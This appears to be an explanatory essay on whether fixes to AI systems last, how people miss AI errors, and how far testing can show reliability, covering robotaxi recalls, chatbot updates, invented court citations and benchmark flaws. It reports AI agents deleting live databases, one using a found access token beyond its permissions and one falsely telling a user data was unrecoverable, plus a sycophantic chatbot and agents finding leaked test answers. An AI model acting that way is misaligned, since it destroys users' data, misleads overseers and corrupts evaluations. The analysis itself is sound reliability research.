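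According to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the school-bus fault, the software also set the wrong priority, putting getting out of the bus's way above staying still. The car in San Antonio had detected the water. Better recognition of buses, water and barriers would not have been enough in these cases. The cars also need to respond correctly when two rules conflict, and there are far more combinations of rules than individual rules.

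### Two updates that made language models worse

Updates can also make language models worse, and this is often harder to notice because a slightly worse answer looks much like an ordinary one. When a self-driving car illegally passes a school bus, the error is obvious and the bus has a camera to record it.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

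The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an additional reward in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so user feedback helped cause the fault.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so the company had only a few testers' impressions to weigh against good scores. It released the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

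Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 came from three faults in the software that runs its Claude models, not from training, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

- From 5 August, some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic shared work between servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.
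- On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on some servers. The models occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, or obvious errors in code.
- At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that picks each next word, and removed a workaround from December 2024 that it thought it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Once it was gone, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

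The third fault is the clearest case of a repair that backfired. In December, the engineers fixed a symptom without knowing its cause. When they later fixed what they thought was the cause, they removed the December fix, which was all that had protected users from the real cause.

Anthropic tests its models on benchmarks and tries changes on a small group of servers first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores hardly changed. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made users' complaints look inconsistent. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to users' conversations, so they couldn't easily look up the bad answers. Privacy is a good reason to limit access, but the limits slow down fixes.

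OpenAI and Anthropic could both undo a bad update by going back to an earlier version, which took OpenAI about a day. Both also promised better tests, including one for sycophancy at OpenAI and more sensitive checks on live systems at Anthropic. These should catch the same faults if they return but may miss new ones. For example, a test for sycophancy won't detect stray Thai characters.

### How the average can improve while faults keep appearing

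A simple model shows how steep improvement and a steady supply of new faults can go together. Suppose each release removes a share r of the current failure rate but introduces new faults that cause a failures per million miles. If λ is the failure rate before a release, the rate after it is

(1 − r)λ + a

Suppose a system starts with one failure per million miles, r is 30% and a is 0.03. After ten releases the failure rate is about 0.125, an improvement of nearly 90%. But it can never fall below a/r, which is 0.1, because at that point each release removes 0.03 and adds 0.03. By the tenth release, the original faults cause less than a quarter of the remaining failures, and the rest come from faults that updates introduced.

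Developers can lower the limit by testing updates more thoroughly, which reduces a, or by fixing more faults per release, which raises r. If a shrinks in proportion to the failure rate, there is no limit above zero. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound for ordinary software gives some hope that this can happen, since it eventually covers faults introduced by repairs too. But the bound applies once developers stop adding faults faster than use exposes them, and a company that keeps releasing new features may never reach that stage.

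Expansion into new conditions can cause new failures. When Waymo's cars started using freeways more, they met ramp closures that their experience on city streets had not prepared them for. Expansion also gives a system more chances to fail. Waymo's weekly mileage at least doubled between October 2025 and June 2026, so the failure rate per mile had to fall by at least half to keep the number of failures a week from rising.

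Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that a learned system can improve greatly while in service, but it doesn't show that any particular fault is gone for good. The school-bus violations came back after a repair, and the flood fault apparently persisted through more than four years of updates. Amodei's remark that models keep the skills they have learned is too optimistic for systems that developers keep changing. Waymo's cars already stopped for school buses, and an update to another part of the software made some of them drive off again.

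The school-bus, flood and construction incidents may not have noticeably changed the crash figures. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, and the benchmark excludes freeways. Someone would have had to follow the three recalls as well as the crash rate to see both the faults and the reduction in injuries.

### Data that would show whether fixes converge

Waymo could answer much of this question with data it probably already has. For school buses, the right measure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus, reported separately for each software release. Blad reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week. If there were 4,000 a week and a faulty release caused one violation in every 2,000, there would be 30 violations in a 15-week term. A fix that cut the rate to a tenth would leave about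 three, so one term would be enough to see a difference of that size.

Waymo could also report failures on a fixed set of roads separately from failures in newly opened areas. If the rate on the old roads keeps falling, and each new area starts out worse but improves in the same way, fixes are accumulating and most new failures come from expansion. If the rate on the old roads stops falling while updates continue, the updates are probably adding faults about as fast as they remove them.

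If researchers knew when a few dozen faults first entered the software, they could estimate how much of the remaining failure rate comes from updates. The school-bus recall report includes this information, and the flood report includes part of it. Researchers could also follow each fix for a year and record whether the same kind of failure returned, from any cause. Counting only failures with the original cause would overstate how well the school-bus fix protected children getting on the bus.

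There is much less evidence on whether fixes to chatbots last, because companies seldom publish failure rates for each update, and changes to the servers can alter a model's answers even when its name and weights stay the same. An outside group could send a fixed, secret set of ordinary requests every day through the same service that customers use, and have people grade a sample of the answers without knowing when each was produced. This test might have detected the change in GPT-4o within a day. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would be much harder to detect, because the group would need thousands of requests a day to distinguish it from normal variation.

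Fixes that restrict where a system operates should be counted separately, because they can lower the failure rate without improving the system. Waymo, for example, first responded to floods and construction zones by keeping its cars away from them. Such a fix counts as lasting only once Waymo has lifted the restriction and the failures haven't come back.

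## Do people catch the errors that remain as use spreads?

Lasting fixes lower the failure rate, but wider use can still raise the number of failures. If the failure rate falls from 1 in 100 uses to 1 in 1,000 while monthly uses grow from 1 million to 100 million, monthly failures rise from 10,000 to 100,000.

Suppose a system's failure rate falls to a tenth of what it was while total use grows a hundredfold. If all the growth comes from new users, each person is safer, encountering a tenth as many failures as before. But if there are ten times as many users and each uses the system ten times as often, each person encounters as many failures as before.

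The failure rate is the right figure for someone choosing how to do a task, because they can compare it with the rate for other methods. The total matters to whoever has to deal with everyone's failures, such as a court that receives thousands of filings.

A rise in AI failures can still be good news if AI replaces something worse. More Waymo cars mean more Waymo crashes, but fewer injuries overall if people would otherwise have driven those miles. Invented court cases, however, are almost all additional errors, because lawyers hardly ever made them up before AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026), the UCLA law professor Eugene Volokh says that until a few years ago it was basically unheard of for a lawyer to discuss a case that didn't exist.

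People also catch some errors before they do harm:

uncaught failures = exposure × failure rate × share that people miss

Suppose 1% of a tool's answers are wrong and a careful reader catches nine in ten of the mistakes, so errors get through in 0.1% of answers. If the tool improves until only 0.1% of its answers are wrong, but the reader stops checking, errors still get through in 0.1% of answers. The reader saves a lot of time, but whoever relies on the answers is no better off.

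### Better systems get harder work

People reasonably give a system harder work when it improves. If handing over a task saves one hour and a failure loses five, delegating saves time on average when the failure rate is below 20%. A new model that cuts the failure rate on that task from 30% to 15% therefore makes it worth delegating. Once people delegate it, the system's record includes tasks that it fails 15% of the time.

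Giving an AI system a larger share of hard tasks can raise its observed failure rate even as it improves at both easy and hard ones. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and an office gives it nine easy tasks for every hard one. It fails on 3.8% of its tasks overall. A new model halves both rates, and the office starts giving it equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. The agent now fails on 5.5% of its tasks.

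The same reasoning leads people to supervise less. If a review takes ten minutes and catches every failure, and an unnoticed failure wastes five hours, reviewing saves time only while the agent fails on more than one task in 30. Below that rate, a sensible manager would stop reviewing and accept the occasional loss. That would be a mistake if a rare failure wasted much more than five hours.

The evidence that this shift is happening comes mostly from people in the industry. Fortune (2025) reported in July that companies were increasingly presenting coding tools as autonomous agents that could write and deploy software, rather than only as assistants. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes a similar change at Railway, which hosts customers' software. Its users used to be mostly engineers, but many now come through an agent and have a much wider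 range of experience. Some let the agent do most of the work. Neither account measures how much harder or less supervised the work has become.

### Why people check less as errors grow rarer

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined control rooms in which machines ran an industrial process and a person watched for faults. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. She argued that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

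Operators' skills fade too. An operator who only watches gets little practice, and then has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training operators.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and practice alone doesn't prevent it.

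*AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to people who approve an AI agent's plans before it acts. The plans are often 50 or 100 lines long and written in a tone of complete conviction, and most of them are fine. If one plan in 50 contained a serious mistake, a reviewer who read 20 plans a day would encounter a mistake every two or three days on average. If only one in 1,000 did, the average gap between mistakes would be ten working weeks.

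Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but hallucinations are plausible by definition. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), Dan Klein, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of an AI company, is not reassured that there are fewer of them.

### Following bad advice four times in five

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how often people accept a chatbot's mistakes. The two University of Pennsylvania researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small extra sample. Participants answered seven questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

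In a laboratory experiment with 359 people, two thirds could consult ChatGPT on any question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer the rest of the time, with a short explanation either way. Those with access consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

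The last experiment repeated the test online with 450 people. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows the percentage of questions people answered correctly.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Online, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
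| Online, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the laboratory, they rated their confidence at 77% with it and 65% without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall noticeably when they happened to get more wrong answers.

Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, a 30-second limit reduced accuracy from 20% to 12% on questions the chatbot got wrong.

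Relying on such a chatbot can still be reasonable. If it is right a share q of the time, and people treat it as they did in the laboratory, their accuracy will be 0.710q + 0.315(1 − q). This is higher than the 45.8% they managed alone if q is above about 36%, and it reaches 67% if q is 90%. The results show that having a person read the chatbot's answer before accepting it is a weak safeguard against its errors, but they don't show that people should have ignored the chatbot.

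The experiments didn't directly test whether people check less when errors are rarer, because the chatbot was equally unreliable throughout. A better test would give separate groups chatbots that were wrong 50%, 10% and 1% of the time, and compare the share of wrong answers each group rejected.

### What helps people notice mistakes

Rewards and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. People also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, but they still accepted well over half of the wrong ones. Shaw and Nave gave the same participants both rewards and feedback, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Immediate feedback also requires someone who already knows the right answer. A lawyer who cites an invented case may not hear about it from a judge until weeks later, if at all.

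Medical students at Yale did better, in a study that Axios describes. They revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had symptoms, but the quality of the students' notes generally did not fall. The students could compare the draft with their own notes, while most people who ask a chatbot a question have nothing similar to compare its answer with. One in five students thought the tool might make them worse at learning to write good notes, which is Bainbridge's worry about fading skills.

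The design of the system may also help people catch errors. More automation brings bigger benefits when it works and bigger problems when it fails, according to NASA slides on human factors. The proposal there is to make automation more transparent, so that people keep track of what it is doing. Showing users how confident a system is should also help, but only if its confidence drops when it is wrong. The confidence of the most accurate agent that Rabanser and colleagues tested barely dropped when it was wrong, so displaying it would have directed people's attention to the wrong places about as often as the right ones.

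Evidence that training helps is weaker. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent people from relying too much on automated advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were better at resisting wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were worse at it, but a company can't easily change its employees' temperament through training.

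### A second model makes many of the same mistakes

If people check badly, another AI model could check instead. This works well when models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce a match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options.

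In a second set, with 349 models and where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Suppose two models are both wrong on the same 50 questions, and a person checks only the questions on which they disagree. If the wrong answers were random, about 17 of the 50 would match, and the person would miss them. At the rate Kim and colleagues found, 30 would match. Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. The graders marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves, so they overstated the accuracy of weaker models. They understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

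*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure for legal questions: models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote may have done worse partly because weak models counted as much as strong ones. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user wouldn't know which one to believe.

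A checker is more likely to catch an error if it consults a different source of information. For example, software can look up whether a court case exists in court records, without relying on another model.

### Invented cases in court filings

Courts have the best public record of errors that users failed to catch. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI system made up. It includes a few in which the court didn't confirm that anyone had used AI, and leaves out those in which invented material was only alleged.

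The table's total for May 2026 is his own. The other totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and the legal-technology company Vaquill, which both took them from his site on other dates.

| Date | Cases | New cases per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
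| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The database grew much faster in 2026 than in 2025, but its growth has been steady since December. Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States.

An analysis of 3,609 errors from such cases found that 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). In 60% of the American cases, the people responsible were representing themselves. They often can't afford a lawyer and are poorly equipped to notice a wrong citation.

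Trained readers miss these errors too. The Los Angeles Times describes a custody dispute over a Labrador called Kyra in which one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm didn't notice and cited them as well, including in a draft order that a judge then signed.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft that a Louisiana lawyer had written with Claude. Despite this warning, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a course.

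Lawyers at a Maryland firm checked their cases too early to catch the errors that an AI tool introduced into quotations while editing their briefs. They said they had found the cases in Westlaw, a standard legal database, before using the tool, according to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026).

Several companies now sell software that checks citations before a lawyer files them. A lookup can show that a case doesn't exist or doesn't contain a quotation attributed to it, and these two kinds of error make up nearly three quarters of those in the analysis. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes more careful reading. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% even in AI legal research tools that retrieve cases before they answer.

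### Agents that deleted live databases

People at least have time to read a court filing, but an AI agent with access to a company's systems can do damage before anyone checks its work.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. During a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune reports. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it by hand. If he had believed the agent, the loss might have become permanent. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its tools for undoing changes.

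Replit's changes protected only Replit's customers. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds. It left some rental firms unable to find bookings for customers who had come to collect their cars.

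The agent had run into a problem with login details and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token on the user's machine that gave it full control of the company's Railway account, and used it to delete the volume with one command. Abdelwahab explains that someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent directly to Railway's servers took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to such commands.

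Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said the company had been using the best model on sale and had given it explicit safety rules. Landymore cautions in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation of what it did. But Railway confirmed both the command and its effect.

Such accidents still happen with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database mistaken for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

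Nobody can review a command that takes effect in seconds unless the system delays it. Bainbridge wrote that failures this fast need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Limits on an agent's access and delays before permanent deletion both work even if the person in charge has stopped paying attention.

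### Why incident counts can't give a failure rate

An error enters a public record only after the user has missed it and someone else has noticed it:

recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × share that users miss × share that others notice and record

Charlotin's database gained about three quarters more cases per day in the months after 2025 than in the second half of that year. Any of the four factors could have caused that increase. If people prepared twice as many filings with AI and the last two factors stayed the same, the failure rate per filing fell, but nobody records how many filings people prepare with AI.

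eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because people would then also have found more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is weak evidence, since courts seldom go back to check the citations in finished cases.

The record is also far from complete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons: many invented citations go unnoticed, judges don't mention many of those they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom appear in the databases that researchers search.

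Database deletions are even harder to count. The Replit and PocketOS cases became known because the customers posted about them on X, and if a company quietly restores a backup, the incident goes unrecorded. Incident records can also misstate the harm. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with AI-generated text in an international incident database, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back.

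A court could estimate a failure rate by drawing 2,000 recent filings at random, asking the parties whether they used AI, and checking every citation. If 1% of the filings contained an invented case, the court would find about 20, including those that the opposing lawyers and the judge had missed. Hosting companies could estimate a similar rate for deletions. Railway's 48-hour delay lets it count how many deletions agents request and how many of those their users cancel, though this count would miss mistakes that nobody notices in time.

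## Can testing show that a system is reliable enough?

A random sample of 2,000 court filings would give a fair estimate of the rate of an error that affects one filing in 100, but would almost certainly miss an error that affects one in a million. Any test has a similar limit, which depends mainly on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

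(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this result the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials.

If a system passes all 500 tasks in a benchmark, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.6%, or one failure in 167 uses. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 61% chance of getting a perfect score on that benchmark, so you can't use a perfect score to tell it apart from a system that fails once in a billion uses.

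Showing that a system fails at most once in a million uses takes three million trials without a failure. A person who checked one answer a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 25 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. If the checker notices only half of all failures, it would take six million trials with no failure noticed to show the same reliability.

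The trials also have to be independent samples of real use. Running the same 500 tasks 6,000 times gives three million runs but tests only those 500 tasks. An agent that always misfiles handwritten forms could pass every run if none of the tasks involved handwriting.

### How far a car has to drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to self-driving cars. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

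Injury rates take much less driving to establish than death rates do, because injuries are about 70 times as common and the distance required is roughly three divided by the rate.

| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
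| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The test in the second row allows some failures, and cars that really are 20% better have an 80% chance of passing it. It requires far more driving because a small difference between two rates is hard to distinguish from chance. By the same formula, cars with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles.

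Fleets have grown since 2016. By June 2026, Waymo's was driving more than four million miles a week. At four million miles a week, a fleet would take 16 months to drive 275 million miles, but 53 years to drive 11 billion.

These calculations assume that the car and the way people use it don't change, as Strigini (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He accepts Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Each software update weakens that evidence, because the earlier miles tested a different system. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, gets new software and drives another four million without one. If we count only the miles with the new software, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate is 75 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the human rate. If we count all the miles, the bound is about the same as the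 human rate.

How much the miles driven before an update count as evidence about the new version depends on what the update changed, which is hard to judge. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared when an update to one part of the software made an older feature malfunction. Within a few weeks of each release, a large fleet that is much safer than human drivers could drive enough miles to show that its injury rate is lower. But developers will usually replace a release long before it has driven far enough to test whether its death rate is lower too.

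### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aircraft engineers need far lower failure rates than car makers do. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails about once in 10 billion hours. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

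They then considered whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. This long tail limits how much optimists can infer from a steep early improvement.

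Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely and run quickly in tests. By Butler and Finelli's figures, 1.3 years of testing could in theory show that a system meets the same target if it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. They warn that this is optimistic, partly because someone also has to determine whether each output is right.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different route. Suppose every possible failure rate seems equally plausible before testing. If a system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is

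t / (t + s)

The system therefore has only a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. To be 99.9% sure that it will run for the next 1,000 hours without failing, engineers would first need to see it run for 999,000 hours without a failure. They could justify more confidence only if they already had strong reasons to think the system was reliable, and they would need evidence for those reasons too.

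Most AI systems don't need to be as reliable as flight software. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that engineers can scientifically justify "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Showing that an agent is right at least 99.9% of the time takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing 99.999% takes 300,000. Running that many trials is feasible if software grades the results, but they only demonstrate reliability if the grading is correct.

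### Tests with wrong answers

The answers that tests grade against are often wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked the tasks in τ-bench. In one, the airline's policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. The customer doesn't want to do either, but the official answer is to pay $150 anyway, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

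On its *Benchmark* page for the original airline test, Princeton acknowledges faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report finding faults in 25 of the same tasks before they learned of Cuadron and colleagues' work. The two groups agreed on 20 faulty tasks.

When Kirgis and colleagues left out the tasks they considered faulty, the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks all five times. Even an agent that followed the airline's policy perfectly could hardly have scored much above 50% on the original test. The test's maintainers published corrected tasks in March 2026 and marked the original version, which Yao and colleagues created, as outdated.

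Errors in a test's answer key also hide real failures. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and developers may dismiss every remaining error as noise. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined parts of 15 well-known benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and checked it by hand if at least one model's answer differed from the official one. This method misses a faulty question if every model gives the official answer.

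Researchers removed 27 bad questions from a set of 300 simple arithmetic problems and corrected three answers. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so more than three quarters of the apparent errors came from flaws in the test. The remaining 4.3 were real mistakes. On a similar problem, for example, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded the answer up to 738.

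Vendrow and colleagues tested models from January 2025 and earlier, so current models may do much better. One of them, OpenAI's o1, got all 273 cleaned arithmetic problems right. By the rule of three, this shows only that its failure rate on such problems was probably below 1.1%.

### Tests with leaked answers

Other faults make scores too high. Researchers at Princeton University found three ways agents in their reliability study could find the answers to GAIA. The folder available to the agent contained a file with the correct answer. The names of other folders revealed that the task came from GAIA. Agents also often visited websites that had copied the questions and answers. The researchers removed the answers and the telltale names, and blocked the most common of these sites.

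The same audit found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Errors that raise a score can partly cancel out errors that lower it, so a test can be flawed even when the overall score looks plausible.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the records of what agents did, rather than just counting passes. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo passed about the same share of airline tasks in all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini to give in to persistent customers and break company policy.

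AI models can help read the records, but people still have to check their findings. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to look for faulty tasks, it flagged 23 of the 25 they had found by hand, plus 12 they considered sound.

### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers can learn more from each test question by asking it many times, because a model that answers safely once may still give a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a bad answer for each question in a small test, then uses the riskiest questions to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

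Each question has some probability of producing a bad answer. Let Q(n) be the value that this probability exceeds for only one question in n. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) falls by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 produces a bad answer once in a million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by one third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of one third gives 6.1, so the forecast for the riskiest question in 10,000 is about one bad answer in 460 attempts. For the riskiest in 100,000, the forecast is about one in 60.

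In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. A factor of ten is a large error for a buyer who needs a precise failure rate, but a developer can still use the forecast to anticipate failures that ordinary tests have not triggered.

The method assumes that people ask the same kinds of question in use as in the test, and that the trend continues beyond the test. It is sensitive to chance because it relies on only the ten riskiest questions. It also needs an automatic way to recognise a bad answer. The experiments above looked for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, which software can recognise by keywords, but a plausible false date or a subtly wrong refund is harder to detect.

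*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the worst case from individual questions, and reports reliable results on 7,725 questions. But the researchers used 30% of the questions to predict risks in the other 70%, so the forecast covered only about 2.3 times as many questions as the test. This is weak evidence about deployments thousands of times as large as the test.

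### Abstaining with a guarantee

A system can also limit its errors by abstaining when its confidence is low. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for choosing the confidence threshold so that errors stay below a set rate. For example, a company might have 999 typical customer questions to which it knows the answers.

1. The chatbot answers every question and gives a confidence score for each answer.
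2. The company ranks the wrong answers by confidence, highest first.
3. It sets the threshold at the tenth score in this ranking.
4. In use, the chatbot answers only if its confidence is above the threshold.

The chance that the chatbot answers the next question wrongly is then at most 1%. We can show this by giving each question a score equal to the chatbot's confidence if its answer is wrong, and zero if it is right. The chatbot can answer the new question wrongly only if that question has one of the ten highest scores among all 1,000, counting the new one. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the chance of this is at most ten in 1,000. More generally, with n checked questions and the k-th highest score as the threshold, the limit is k/(n + 1).

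This guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are, but bad scores make the chatbot less useful. If it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, the threshold will be so high that it hardly answers anything. The 1% is also a share of all questions, including those the chatbot doesn't answer, so if it answers only a tenth of them, up to a tenth of its answers could be wrong. Conformal prediction still requires large tests, because guaranteeing at most one error in a million questions would take at least 999,999 checked questions.

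The guarantee fails under distribution shift, when new questions no longer come from the same source as the checked ones. If the chatbot gets 5% of hard questions and 0.5% of easy ones wrong, its error rate is within the 1% limit when a tenth of the questions are hard, but rises to 2.75% when half are. Slack in the thresholds can absorb some shift, as it did for the medical summaries in *CARE*, but the company can't know in advance whether it will be enough.

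### Releasing in stages and watching the results

Since no test covers everything, developers often release a system to a few users first and expand if nothing goes wrong. The rule of three can help them plan the stages. After n uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so another m uses should produce at most 3m/n failures on average. That limit is about three failures if the next stage is as large as all earlier use combined, and about 30 if it is ten times as large.

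Staged release relies on early users resembling later ones, somebody noticing failures, and the developer being able to withdraw the system before it does much harm. A stage of 10,000 uses will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one use in 1,000, but has only about a 10% chance of revealing one that affects one in 100,000. Early users may also miss a failure, as happened when the small group who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update seemed to like it.

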